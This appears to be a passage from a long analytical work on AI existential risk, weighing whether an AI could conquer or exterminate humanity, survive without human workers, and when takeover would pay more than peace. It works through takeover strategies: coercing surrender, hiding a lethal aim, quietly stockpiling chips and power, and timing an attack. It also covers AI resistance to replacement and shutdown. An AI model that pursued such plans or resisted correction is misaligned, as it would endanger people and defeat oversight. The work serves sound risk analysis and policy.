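The Existential Risk Observatory, an Amsterdam organisation that studies threats to humanity's survival, replied to RAND in June 2025. It first objected that a superintelligence would have no reason to limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and global heating. It argued that RAND's team, by considering only these, had tried to predict the plans of something much cleverer than themselves.

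The objection is fair, because the failure of three methods doesn't rule out a fourth. But the main obstacle the team found was that people live far apart and would hide, and an unknown method would also have to reach all of them. Anyone who replies that a superintelligence would find a way may be right, but that reply makes the claim impossible to disprove.

The Observatory's other, more important objection is that Vermeer and colleagues asked whether an AI could kill practically everyone in one campaign, which conquerors rarely try to do. Conquerors show enough strength, and destroy enough of the other side's ability to resist, to make people give up. An AI that gained control this way could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. So the important question is how hard gaining control would be, and the Observatory thinks it would be far easier than killing everyone.

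Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. The Netherlands surrendered after the bombing killed about 1,150 of its nine million inhabitants, or roughly 0.01%. In RAND's calculation, even the death of 99.99% of humanity would not be enough to cause extinction.

The example supports the general point, but the percentage is misleading. The figure of 1,150 covers attacks on Rotterdam from 10 May onwards, and 711 of those deaths came in the raid of 14 May. The whole campaign killed about 2,300 Dutch soldiers and more than 3,000 civilians, or 0.06% of the population. The Dutch were also already losing. German forces held most of the east and had broken into the defended centre of the country, the Dutch air force had practically ceased to exist, and the army was short of ammunition and could expect no useful help. When the Germans threatened to bomb Utrecht as well, General Winkelman,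 the Dutch commander, decided that further resistance was futile. The bombing probably affected when the Dutch surrendered more than whether they lost.

Britain, by contrast, kept fighting through much heavier bombing. Between September 1940 and May 1941, the German air force killed more than 40,000 British civilians. As a share of the national population, that was about seven times the death toll in Rotterdam. But Britain still had an air force, a navy and the sea around it.

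Pape's *Hammer and Anvil* (2022) summarises a study of 40 strategic air campaigns from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991. Making civilians suffer rarely, if ever, forced a government to give in. Governments gave in when they saw that their military strategy could not succeed. This supports the Observatory's point about destroying the ability to resist, but not its suggestion that a few deaths are usually enough. Pape adds that even successful coercion generally takes almost as long, and costs almost as much, as fighting to the end.

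How people resist also matters. American bombing achieved little against North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968, when the North was supporting a guerrilla war. Less destructive bombing achieved more in 1972, after the North had switched to a conventional invasion with large forces that aircraft could attack. An AI might therefore defeat the world's armies quickly and then struggle to control scattered people with no army to attack. However, most people live in cities and depend on food and power from elsewhere. If an AI controlled those supplies, people in cities might have to obey it even if guerrillas held out in the mountains.

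The Dutch surrender was also incomplete. The queen and the government escaped to London, many Dutch ships sailed to Britain, and the colonies in the East Indies were unaffected. Troops in Zeeland fought on for three more days. Five years later, Allied armies drove the Germans out. If an AI took over everywhere, humanity would have no allies to wait for, so its surrender would be more final than the Dutch one. But if the takeover left any country or large region free, people could continue to resist from there.

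Surrender also depends on what people expect to happen next. The Dutch who laid down their arms could expect most of their countrymen to live, and the German governor soon promised them friendship. People who knew they would all die anyway would gain nothing by surrendering. An AI that meant to kill everyone would therefore have to hide that aim until resistance was over. This is one of the requirements that Vermeer and colleagues identified, and it also applies to the Observatory's route.

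The murder of Jews in the Netherlands under German occupation is evidence that control makes killing easier. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Netherlands*, the occupiers made Jews register in January 1941, and nearly 160,000 people did so, including people from mixed marriages. From the summer of 1942, the Germans and their Dutch collaborators deported about 107,000 Jews, of whom only 5,200 survived. Dutch officials and policemen did much of the work. Fewer than a quarter of Dutch Jews survived the Holocaust. An army still fighting its way across the country could not have found and killed so large a share of one group.

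The same history shows that controlling a country does not guarantee killing everyone targeted there. Both the killers and the people who escaped them depended on local help. Between 25,000 and 30,000 Jews went into hiding with help from the Dutch underground, and two-thirds of them survived. Survival rates also varied greatly between occupied countries, with about 60% of the Jews in Belgium and 75% of those in France surviving the occupation.

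Unlike in the Dutch case, nobody would be safe from an AI that wanted to kill all of humanity, so nobody could shelter others from a position of safety. But human collaborators would also be victims, and would have every reason to stop helping once they realised it. The AI might get people to do most of the killing by setting them against one another, but it would need machines to find and kill the last of them. The Dutch case therefore cannot show how thorough a machine would be without human helpers.

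Unlike the German occupiers, the AI might also have as long as it needed. If 800,000 people survived a first attack and the AI found and killed half of those remaining each year, then, ignoring births, about 3,100 would be left after eight years, which is close to Vermeer's minimum, and probably none after twenty. The real decline would slow down because the people who hid best would take longer to find. Still, a population large enough to recover from a single disaster might not survive an attacker that kept searching.

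After a complete takeover, an AI would control the physical systems and have less need to deceive anyone. Of the four requirements on RAND's list, it would still have to meet only two, the aim of killing everyone and the ability to keep running without people. An AI that still needed human engineers could control humanity for decades, but it could not kill everyone without killing the engineers who kept it running.

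## Whether an AI could survive without people

An AI that killed the engineers who kept it running might not survive long without them. AI Impacts, an organisation that researches the future of AI, argues this in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would be at least as deadly as if everyone on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a conflict, and that the AI would probably lose too if everyone dropped dead in a world like today's.

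People had made the point before, but seldom at length. In *Wanted*, an older post on the forum LessWrong, a writer cataloguing ideas about AI safety asked readers for arguments that AIs would always need something from people. The writer had often heard the claim but had found only two sources for it.

### What an AI runs on

AI Impacts describes how AI depends on people. AI chips need electricity, which comes from power stations that people operate. Power stations and the lines that connect them have many parts that break, and other people make the replacements. The chips last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with steps scattered across the world and only a few important companies at each. Much of the necessary skill isn't written down. Engineers learn it from other engineers, and organisations that have tried to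 copy it have struggled.

The grid would probably fail first. According to a National Geographic article about zombies, power stations that burn fossil fuels shut down within 24 hours if their fuel stops arriving, and each shutdown disturbs the rest of the grid. A grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, so when one station stops, the others must produce more or some customers must lose power. If neither happens, safety equipment disconnects more stations. According to The Straight Dope's *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, how long the power lasts depends on how long each station can run unattended and how many must fail before the whole grid goes down.

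Without people, an AI could keep the electricity grid running for longer than it would last unattended. It could balance supply and demand from the control room and cut off homes and shops that no longer needed power. Hydroelectric dams could keep generating without fuel deliveries. But software can't unload coal or lift a fallen line, so an unprepared AI would probably have power for days or weeks. Data centres have backup generators, but those need fuel deliveries too.

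Chips would last much longer, though estimates of how long differ. SpaceDaily reports that critics of the AI companies' accounting put the realistic lifespan at two or three years, while the chipmaker Nvidia defends an estimate of four to six. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* gives one to three years for chips in heavy use, but its source is an anonymous Google employee. The programmer Sean Goedecke collects evidence for longer lifespans. Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips working at full capacity, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100 chip, introduced in 2020. Part of the disagreement is about when an old chip stops being worth the electricity it uses. An AI that couldn't get new chips would use the old ones until they broke, and could run them slower and cooler to make them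 last.

The hidden data centre from the discussion of escape had 5,000 chips running 10,000 copies of a leading 2026 model. SpaceDaily cites a Meta study that found an annual chip failure rate of 9%. Goedecke mentions a university cluster that reportedly lost less than 20% of its chips in six years, or under 3.7% a year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a higher rate from IBM, which saw hardware failures of 2 to 5% a month in its AI infrastructure. Those failures include other equipment, and the manufacturer could repair many of them, but not after everyone had died.

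| Failures, with no repairs or replacements | Chips after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% a year (university cluster) | 4,800 | 4,200 | 3,400 | 2,400 |
| 9% a year (Meta) | 4,600 | 3,100 | 1,900 | 760 |
| 2% a month (IBM's lower figure) | 3,900 | 1,500 | 440 | 40 |

The table assumes that old chips fail no more often than new ones, so its later columns are too high. At Meta's failure rate, the AI would still have about 3,900 copies after ten years if it had electricity.

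An AI that could not replace its chips would lose the ability to train better successors before it lost the ability to think. Copies of the AI could run on separate chips, but a large training run links thousands of chips, and one failure can interrupt them all. According to a survey cited in *ReviveMoE*, Meta spent 56% of the training time for its language model OPT-175B dealing with failures. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) used two and a half years of error records from a large American AI system to project that larger systems would need 5 to 20% spare capacity to cope with failed chips. An AI with a shrinking stock of chips would not have that spare capacity.

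### Whether the AI could take over the work

In response to one of four objections, AI Impacts accepts that an AI clever enough to kill everyone might work out how to run a power station or a chip plant. But it says the AI couldn't be confident of this until it had tried, and would be risking its whole future on skills it had never used. Good robots wouldn't remove this uncertainty either. Most people have hands that could do a chip engineer's job, but they would need years to learn it.

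One reader on LessWrong replied that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant must already be competent enough to have secured its independence. That doesn't follow, because an AI could be able to kill everyone long before it could maintain electrical transformers. The same reader also said that such an AI would foresee the problem. It probably would, but then it would wait, as AI Impacts thinks a sensible AI would. Another reader thought an AI could probably recover any human skill eventually, if it knew the skill had existed and could see and handle things as well as a person. This is plausible if the AI has decades, but much less so if the power fails within a week.

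The AI could avoid the gamble by practising beforehand. AI Impacts replies that people would easily notice an AI practising chip-making, though they would struggle to tell whether it was lying about its goals. It adds that asking an AI to prove it could rebuild itself from nothing would be obviously dangerous.

This is the weakest of its replies. It has the same flaw as the checkpoints Richards and colleagues proposed, because each step would look like a gain in productivity. Nobody would have to ask for a machine that could rebuild itself, since hundreds of companies could together give AI most of the same skills by automating their own plants.

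Alternatively, the AI could spare the workers it needed, or persuade them to help until it had learned their jobs. AI Impacts objects that it would have to persuade all the relevant people, who live in many countries and hold many different beliefs, and that this would be much harder than persuading a chosen few. In the conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee, 2026), Ajeya Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people. Those people depend on others in turn. If 20 million essential workers each needed four more people to feed, house and care for them, the AI would have to keep 100 million people alive, so it wouldn't have destroyed humanity, though it might rule them harshly.

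An AI might also not care whether it survived. AI Impacts points out that the usual argument that an AI would kill everyone assumes it has long-term goals, which it would need to survive to pursue. An AI without long-term goals has less reason to seek power. The usual argument therefore doesn't apply to an AI that is indifferent to its survival, but such an AI could still kill for some other reason. AI Impacts notes that some people commit murder and then suicide.

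Incompetence may be a more realistic worry. An AI's dependence on people would deter it from destroying them only if it planned far enough ahead to notice that it needed them. A reader on LessWrong imagined a successor to ChaosGPT, a program someone had set up to play an AI bent on destroying humanity. The successor seizes enough computers and power supplies to wreck civilisation without thinking through what comes next. Later it needs maintenance and tries to contact the people who could do it, but they are gone.

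### Stockpiles and a small base

A commenter on the AI Impacts post complained that it makes no effort to see the problem from the AI's side, and so overstates difficulties that the AI could partly get around. The commenter suggested asking instead what the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company could do to help an AI keep running after everyone had died. In the commenter's view, people might realistically give an AI that much influence within a decade or two.

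An AI could do quite a lot to prepare to survive without people, and much of it would look like ordinary business. The hidden data centre needs about seven megawatts. Solar panels produce on average perhaps a fifth of their peak output, so it would need panels with a peak of about 35 megawatts, covering some 70 hectares, and batteries holding around 100 megawatt-hours for the night. Companies build larger solar farms than that. The AI could run fewer copies of itself in cloudy weeks. If 9% of the 5,000 chips failed each year, the data centre would need 450 replacements a year, so a warehouse with 9,000 spares would last 20 years.

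Commenters on Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* debated whether an AI could rebuild industry from an even smaller base. In their scenario, all humans are dead, and an AI about as able as John von Neumann runs on one chip attached to a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, and each set they connect runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scrap. Solar panels last 25 to 30 years, which gives the AI time to expand. One commenter had expected the AI to run out of electricity within weeks, but accepted that with its own panels it could rebuild industry, though painfully and slowly.

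An AI might not need to rebuild today's chip industry exactly. Companies choose the methods that make chips most cheaply in huge numbers, even if the machines are extremely hard to build. An AI with no competitors could instead build a large number of simpler, much slower machines.

The plan depends on whether the robots can multiply. Their population grows only if each robot, on average, builds more than one working replacement before it breaks down, despite the time it spends on repairs and looking for parts. At 1.2 replacements each, two robots would become about 77 after 20 generations, while at 0.8 they would soon die out. Robots made from scrap would probably be clumsier than the ones that built them, which could push the average below one after a few generations.

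The commenter is right that AI Impacts underrates such preparations. They weaken the claim that killing everyone would be suicide, but the AI would still be taking a serious risk. It would have one attempt at something nobody had ever done, and a flaw in the batteries or a fire in the warehouse could be fatal to it. It would also have to kill everyone without damaging its base, and any survivors who found the solar farm would have good reason to destroy it.

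### How far robots have got

Cotra proposed in early 2026 that forecasters ask when AI will become self-sufficient instead of arguing about when it will become "general". Cotra calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every person had died. Besides repairing what already exists, the AIs would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon and then chips, construct buildings and power stations, and find substitutes when a material ran short. They would also have to cope with their own pollution and with rare disasters such as solar storms. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency could arrive within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

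In the conversation with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance that an AI could survive without people within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree first about robots. Cotra believes that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots each year, and that these robots are of little use mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have many touch sensors, can pick up an egg without crushing it, and heal after a cut. Lee also worries that robots might work for a week and then need a new motor in the elbow. Six years before the conversation, Lee wrote that small delivery robots seemed about to appear on pavements everywhere. The company that made them has grown a lot since then, but the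 robots are still not everywhere.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, agrees with Cotra about robot bodies. People began using remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material in the 1940s, and have since used similar machines for surgery and underwater construction. Amputees farm and weld with a simple metal hook. So a machine controlled by a competent mind can do skilled work with crude hands. Binder reports that trained robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which is progress toward such a mind but far short of repairing a chip plant. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the equipment, perhaps with bigger knobs.

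Making enough robots may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Suppose that factories make 10,000 useful humanoid robots in the first year and double their output every year. After ten years they will have made about ten million. Each robot could work day and night, covering about four full-time jobs, so ten million could replace 40 million people, which is in the range of Cotra's guess. If each robot lasted only a year, about five million would still be in service, because about half of all the robots would have been made in the last year. If each lasted only a week, there would be about 100,000. Lee is right that durability matters, but the robots would need to last for months, not for decades as a human body does.

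Looking at price leads to a similar conclusion. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labor costing $30 an hour. If it broke beyond repair after a week, it would cost nearly $180 an hour. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000, but neither price is much evidence of how long the machine would last in a mine.

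### The last few jobs

Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, because a cheap machine with a human helper usually beats an expensive machine without one. For example, somebody must still climb a telephone pole or crawl under a floor to connect a cable. These tasks are also spread out, so the people needed to do them couldn't all live in one place, and a mine in Chile that needed a person would need one there.

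Chip plants may be the hardest thing for an AI to run without people. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge. AI developers want more chips than TSMC, Taiwan's main manufacturer, can supply, so whoever automated such a plant could make a lot of money. Lee isn't sure, because most routine work in the plants is probably automated already, and the people who remain deal with whatever goes wrong.

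Cotra argues that AI will learn the long list of odd jobs together. Computers first did arithmetic and chess with specialised programs, but then a single kind of training produced systems that could write essays, answer questions and program. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to follow the same course. The analogy is reasonable, but language models had most of the internet to learn from, and nobody has a comparable record of what manual tasks, such as tightening a bolt, feel like.

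The AI could also do without robots. Cotra takes seriously the possibility that a superintelligence would develop tiny machines, partly biological, that made copies of themselves from common materials. Lee thinks developing them could take decades of new science. There is little evidence either way, because such machines would depend on inventions that nobody has made.

### How fast robots could build robots

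Once AI can do nearly all physical work, its remaining dependence on people could disappear quickly. Binder used the American input-output tables for 2017, which show what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to estimate how fast an economy could grow if it made its own workers and reinvested everything. Its output would double roughly every year, or in somewhat under two years allowing for construction delays. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because a new factory is useless without workers.

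A fully automated economy would take several years to get going. In Binder's model of that period, electricity generation takes about four years to double and then two years to double again, while robot production grows from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. This growth starts only when AI can do the cognitive work that people do, and Binder thinks current systems are not close to that.

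*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also predicts that faster research will lead to explosive industrial growth. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview about his work, Binder argues that the economy would still double every year under conservative assumptions and even heavy regulation. He also argues that infrastructure in such an economy would tend to be cheap and disposable, which is consistent with the arithmetic about short-lived robots.

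However, fast growth doesn't show that an AI could survive without people. Binder says that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because workers from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one. That is a good reply to economists who think a few tasks that still need people would stop the growth. But such an economy could reach 20 times its present size and still stop if everyone died. Input-output tables can't rule this out, because they record what industries spend, not which steps only an experienced engineer can do.

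Cotra would like somebody to map the whole system and track how many people could die without affecting the AIs. No such count exists. The number of people the AIs still need would matter well before it reached zero, because if they needed only a few thousand, they could coerce or recruit them. Those people might not need skills. Lee thinks that a decade or more before robots can do everything, AI could run a society by giving instructions through earpieces to workers wearing cameras. This would take tens of millions of workers, and they would have to be willing to put up with it.

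### When killing would stop being suicide

Until AIs are self-sufficient, an AI with long-term goals has a strong reason not to kill everyone. Waiting is also risky, because people might replace the AI or discover what it wants. If the chance of that were 10% a year, the AI would have a 35% chance of lasting ten years. Attacking immediately would still make sense only if it gave the AI a better than 35% chance of ending up with working power stations and chip plants. It almost certainly would not, because current robots are at the stage of folding laundry and the power grid might fail within days without people.

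Nobody will know exactly when AIs stop needing people. Cotra expects a period in which AIs do most of the research, robots do much of the physical work, and it is unclear whether they could replace the few people still involved. The AI might not know either, which could keep it cautious for some years longer. But it could find out by running one mine, one power station and one chip plant without staff and seeing what broke.

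After that, killing people would no longer cut off the AI's electricity. The AI might still have other reasons to spare them, such as trade, but its need for engineers would no longer protect everyone else.

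## When peace would pay the AI more than takeover or killing

An AI that could run its own mines and chip plants would no longer need human engineers, but it might still do better by trading with people or leaving them alone than by killing them. Long before it had those abilities, it would have to decide whether to try for power at all. For both decisions, it would have to compare what it could gain by force with what it could gain peacefully.

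### What an attempt would have to be worth

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described this decision in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), and a year later illustrated it with an employee who thinks about stealing from her company. She could hack the payment system and take about $10 million, but would then have to leave the country and live under another name. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. Her choice depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants the money if she has to spend it in hiding, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears the police. An AI with a chance to take over the world would have to weigh the same things.

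Let p be the chance that the attempt succeeds, S the value of success to the AI (minus whatever it dislikes about the means), F the value of failure, and B the value of its best peaceful alternative. An AI that weighs each outcome by its probability will make the attempt if

p·S + (1 − p)·F > B

which is the same as

p > (B − F) ÷ (S − F)

Suppose that ruling the world is worth 100 to the AI, failure is worth −50 and peace is worth 60. The AI should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 110 ÷ 150, or about 73%. If peace is worth only 10, perhaps because its owners plan to replace it, a chance above 40% is enough. The units are arbitrary, but people evidently don't have to make takeover impossible to prevent it, because they can also make peace worth more to the AI.

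A plan to kill everyone works only if the AI wins and then survives without people. If dying afterwards is as bad for the AI as losing, the plan's chance of success is the chance of winning multiplied by the chance of surviving afterwards. An AI with a 90% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of then surviving has a 45% chance overall. On a scale where losing is worth 0 to the AI and success is worth 100, that is enough if peace is worth 10, but far too low if peace is worth 60.

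Killing people may also damage the world the AI wants to control. Carlsmith imagines someone who would gladly accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but can take it only by bombing it into a nuclear wasteland. If an intact world would be worth 100 to the AI, but a ruined world and peace are each worth 60, it has no reason to attack even if it is certain to win.

| Plan | Chance of winning needed if peace is worth 60 | If peace is worth 10 |
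|---|---|---|
| Take over an intact world | 73% | 40% |
| Kill everyone, with an even chance of surviving afterwards | No chance is high enough | 80% |
| Take over a ruined world worth 60 | No chance is high enough | 55% |

### Why the usual argument skips this step

Early arguments that AI would seize power rarely compared these costs and benefits. Carlsmith explains that writers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagined an AI so capable that it could take over very easily, almost certainly, and by many different routes. If success is certain, the AI can ignore the cost of failure. If it has many routes, it can also get around its own scruples. For example, an AI with a rule against killing might find a plan that involves no killing, or only killing that it doesn't recognise as killing. The inequality then requires only that S be greater than B. This condition is easy to meet, because an AI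 with almost any long-term aim could pursue it at least slightly better if it controlled the whole world.

Bostrom gives the example of an AI that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has done so. Suppose the AI is already 99.9% sure of its paperclip, and that it would lose the paperclip if a takeover failed. It should attack only if it is more than 99.9% sure of winning. As Carlsmith points out, even a 1% chance of failure would make the plan less appealing. The example works only if takeover has practically no downside.

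Even an easy takeover might not appeal to an AI that cared about several things. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make one paperclip and to spend the coming week with their family. Conquering the world would take a month away from home, so this person stays and accepts a little doubt about whether the paperclip will get made. A sufficiently capable AI could conquer the world without leaving home, but this objection assumes an even more powerful AI than the original argument did.

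Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that, if AI improved very quickly, the first superintelligence would be powerful enough for the usual argument to apply. He doesn't think this is obvious, because slightly weaker AIs would already exist, and people could have used them to secure computers and watch for trouble. That helps only if the weaker AIs don't seek power themselves. He thinks human control will probably come to depend on AIs choosing not to seek power or on people managing to limit what AIs can do.

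### Whether almost any goal leads to power

The value of S depends on how much an AI would want power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses mathematics to test the claim that power helps with almost any goal, known as instrumental convergence. He imagines an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected value but has random goals, so nobody can say in advance which outcomes it will prefer. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or to bring them about with greater certainty.

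Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose one option over a second if the first leaves open everything the second does and more. If the first option also extends the agent's reach in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will even take a small risk to get it. To that extent, power is an instrumental goal for almost any agent.

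But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options in a way that predicts what a random agent will do. In the four-future version of his proof, the first option lets the agent rule out one future, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it give one future a one-in-two chance, leaving each of the others with a one-in-six chance.

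An agent that would be happy with any future except one should take the first option, because it can rule out the bad future completely, while the second option would leave a one-in-six risk of it. An agent that would be happy with only one future should take the second option, which gives it an even chance of getting that future instead of one in three. Both agents want power, but different kinds of it, and someone who didn't know their goals couldn't predict which option either would choose.

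This problem disappears when absolute power is available. Whatever an agent wants, being able to bring about any outcome with certainty is at least as good for it as any other position. Tarsney therefore thinks the argument predicts most about AIs with a good chance of near-absolute power. It may predict little about AIs in a world of many powerful rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other options, such as a quiet life. Carlsmith reached much the same conclusion without the proofs.

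Developers also don't choose an AI's goals at random. Carlsmith mentions the researcher Ben Garfinkel's point that most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, but this is no reason to expect a factory-built car not to work. This is a good reply if developers can shape an AI's goals as reliably as engineers build cars, which they cannot yet do. Tarsney doesn't claim they will fail, but notes that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

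### How good peace could be

Matthew Barnett thinks that a lawful transfer of power to AIs could be good and that the AIs would have selfish reasons to prefer it. In a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he argues that an AI obsessed with paperclips could sell its work and buy a huge number of them. A war would be expensive, and everyone whose plans it upset, including other AIs, would have reason to fight back. If the AI lost, people might shut it down. Barnett adds that most people already live among others who don't share their values and could overpower them, yet violent takeovers are rare.

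Another commenter thinks peace might be worth almost nothing to a misaligned AI, because its values might not overlap with human values at all and people might be unable to make a believable promise to share the future with it.

Much of this disagreement is about how an AI's satisfaction grows with its resources. Suppose people offer an AI 1% of the world's resources, and a failed takeover would leave it with nothing. If doubling its resources makes an outcome twice as good, then peace is worth 1 and victory is worth 100, so the AI should attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success is above 1%. But if 1% of the world's resources is enough for nearly everything it wants, peace might be worth 95, and the AI should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 95%. Barnett's argument is therefore much stronger for AIs with modest goals. Nobody knows which kind training will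 produce, though developers could try to avoid goals that no amount of resources can satisfy.

An AI that chooses peace now could also attack later. If its chance of winning rose from 30% to 80% over ten years while peace stayed worth 60, it would keep the peace for most of that time and then attack. To prevent this, people would have to keep improving their offer or stop the AI's power from growing.

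### Rights that make peace worth more

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein (2026) argue that present law makes peace nearly worthless to a misaligned AI. They consider AIs that have moderate power, can plan strategically, and have goals that conflict with people's. The law treats such an AI as its developer's property. If it shares 40% of the company's goals, for example, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI can foresee this, so it has reason to resist, and its resistance gives the company and the government reason to act faster.

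Salib and Goldstein call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off at peace, but each does best by attacking, whatever the other does. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this structure. Each number is the value of an outcome to the side making the choice.

| | The other side stays peaceful | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stay peaceful | 60 | −100 |
| Attack | 80 | −20 |
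| Stay peaceful, with trade worth another 50 | 110 | −100 |

Without trade, attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does. Threatening the AI with punishment would change little, because it already expects its owners to shut it down. A legal right not to be shut down would not be enough either, because people could not convincingly promise to respect it as AI became more capable, and it would benefit the AI only by taking something from people. The two sides also could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because nobody would be left to sue if one of them broke it.

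Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make ordinary contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. An AI might then exchange a cure for a cancer for computing power. Each side gives up something it values less than what it gets, so a long series of small deals could be worth far more than either side could seize by force. The AIs would not need the vote. Once they had property, courts could fine them, which would make other laws about their behaviour easier to enforce.

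In the table, trade makes peace the best response to a peaceful opponent. Peace is still the worst response to an attacker, so each side will keep the peace only if it expects the other to do the same. Trade therefore gives both sides a reason to trust each other, but a false alarm could still start a war.

Rights could also make an AI more dangerous by making it rich. Take an AI that values victory at 100 and failure at −50, as before. Without rights, it values peace at 10, so it would attack only if its chance of winning were above 40%. Its chance is 30%, so it doesn't attack. Rights raise the value of peace to 60, which raises the threshold to about 73%. But if the AI's new wealth also raises its chance of winning to 75%, it attacks. Salib and Goldstein consider this worry and expect rights to reduce the danger overall. They may be right, but that depends on whether rights raise the value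 of peace enough to offset the AI's better chance of winning.

Other proposals differ on whether people should be able to turn an AI off. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give AIs a right to own their weights and the computers they need to exist, as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. It argues that incentives would keep the peace even if an AI had only pretended to be loyal until it got its rights. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies to experts who fear that AI rights would outlaw an off-switch. It argues that the law could balance an AI's rights against people's, as it already does when human rights conflict, and that an off-switch would be at least as safe and practical with AI rights as it is without them. The second approach seems safer while people can still enforce their laws, because cutting off an AI's computers is one of the few punishments that would matter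 to it.

### An AI too strong to punish

No court could enforce a contract against an AI stronger than every government. Thompson (2026), an economist at the University of Mississippi, asks in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* whether such an AI would rob people of everything. Thompson assumes that the AI gives human welfare no weight and wants to make as many paperclips as possible. To make them, it needs zinc, which people own.

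He starts with an AI that people can still punish. The AI does best if it steals the zinc and goes unpunished, next best if it buys the zinc, and worst if it steals and is punished. It will buy if it expects people to punish the theft, which they will do only if punishing costs them less than letting the theft go. If a theft does $100 million of damage, the threat is believable when punishment costs $30 million, but the AI can steal safely when it costs $200 million. A misaligned AI may therefore obey the law in important matters and break it in small ones.

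Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals of equal strength. People can move their zinc production to a rival's territory if the local AI takes too much. Suppose the AI gets 100 this year if it takes everything, but only 10 in each later year because people have moved. If it takes only part of the zinc and leaves people enough to make staying worthwhile, it gets 40 every year. Buying the zinc would be worth only 5 a year, so it never buys.

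Whether the AI skims or steals depends on its patience. Let δ be the value it puts on something next year compared with the same thing this year. A payment of 40 every year is worth 40 ÷ (1 − δ), and taking everything now is worth 100 + 10δ ÷ (1 − δ). Skimming is at least as good when

δ ≥ (100 − 40) ÷ (100 − 10) = 2/3

More generally, the AI compares what it gives up today by skimming with what it would lose each later year by stealing. In this example, it leaves people enough to live on if it values next year at least two-thirds as much as this year.

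In the second extension, a single AI rules everywhere and people cannot leave. The same formula applies, because people who have lost everything will produce less. Thompson compares this AI to a rational autocrat who taxes subjects without ruining them, an idea from the economist Mancur Olson. The AI may limit its own power to tax so that people have more reason to invest. Thompson expects it to be patient, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He warns that designing AIs to care only about the near future, which some researchers recommend as a safety measure, could make a very powerful AI more destructive.

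However, an AI that could run for ever may not expect to survive that long. If it thought it had a 40% chance each year of losing its territory to a rival, it would value next year's zinc at no more than 60% of this year's, and would take everything now. So the rivals who give people somewhere to flee may also make the local AI more impatient.

The third extension deals with an AI that gets only one chance to take anything. People who expect to lose any surplus will produce only what they need to live, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance. Suppose the zinc is worth 50 to the AI on delivery, and it could gain 40 now by using its effort elsewhere. It will pay if it values later delivery at least 80% as much as immediate delivery, and otherwise it will ignore people. Thompson adapts this from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in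 west central Africa before colonial rule.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people cannot credibly threaten punishment, they have nowhere to flee, and the AI cares too little about the future. This usefully corrects the idea that an AI with enough power and the wrong goals must destroy everyone. But people could avoid the worst outcome and still be in a terrible position. Thompson accepts that the AI autocrat could be a slave-owner that would feed, educate and give medical care to its slaves only if that raised their output.

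The last extension is also less reassuring than it looks, because an AI that cannot steal unmined zinc can still take the mine. All three extensions rely on people producing something that the AI wants and cannot get more easily without them.

### Ants, bees and horses

A superintelligence might trade with people instead of killing them if they produced something it wanted. Many people doubt that they would, and often point out that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks ants would have plenty to offer. They could clean places that nobody can reach, for example, or agree to leave a kitchen before its owner put down poison. People don't make such deals because they have no way to explain them to an ant. An AI could talk to people, so it wouldn't face the main obstacle to trading with ants.

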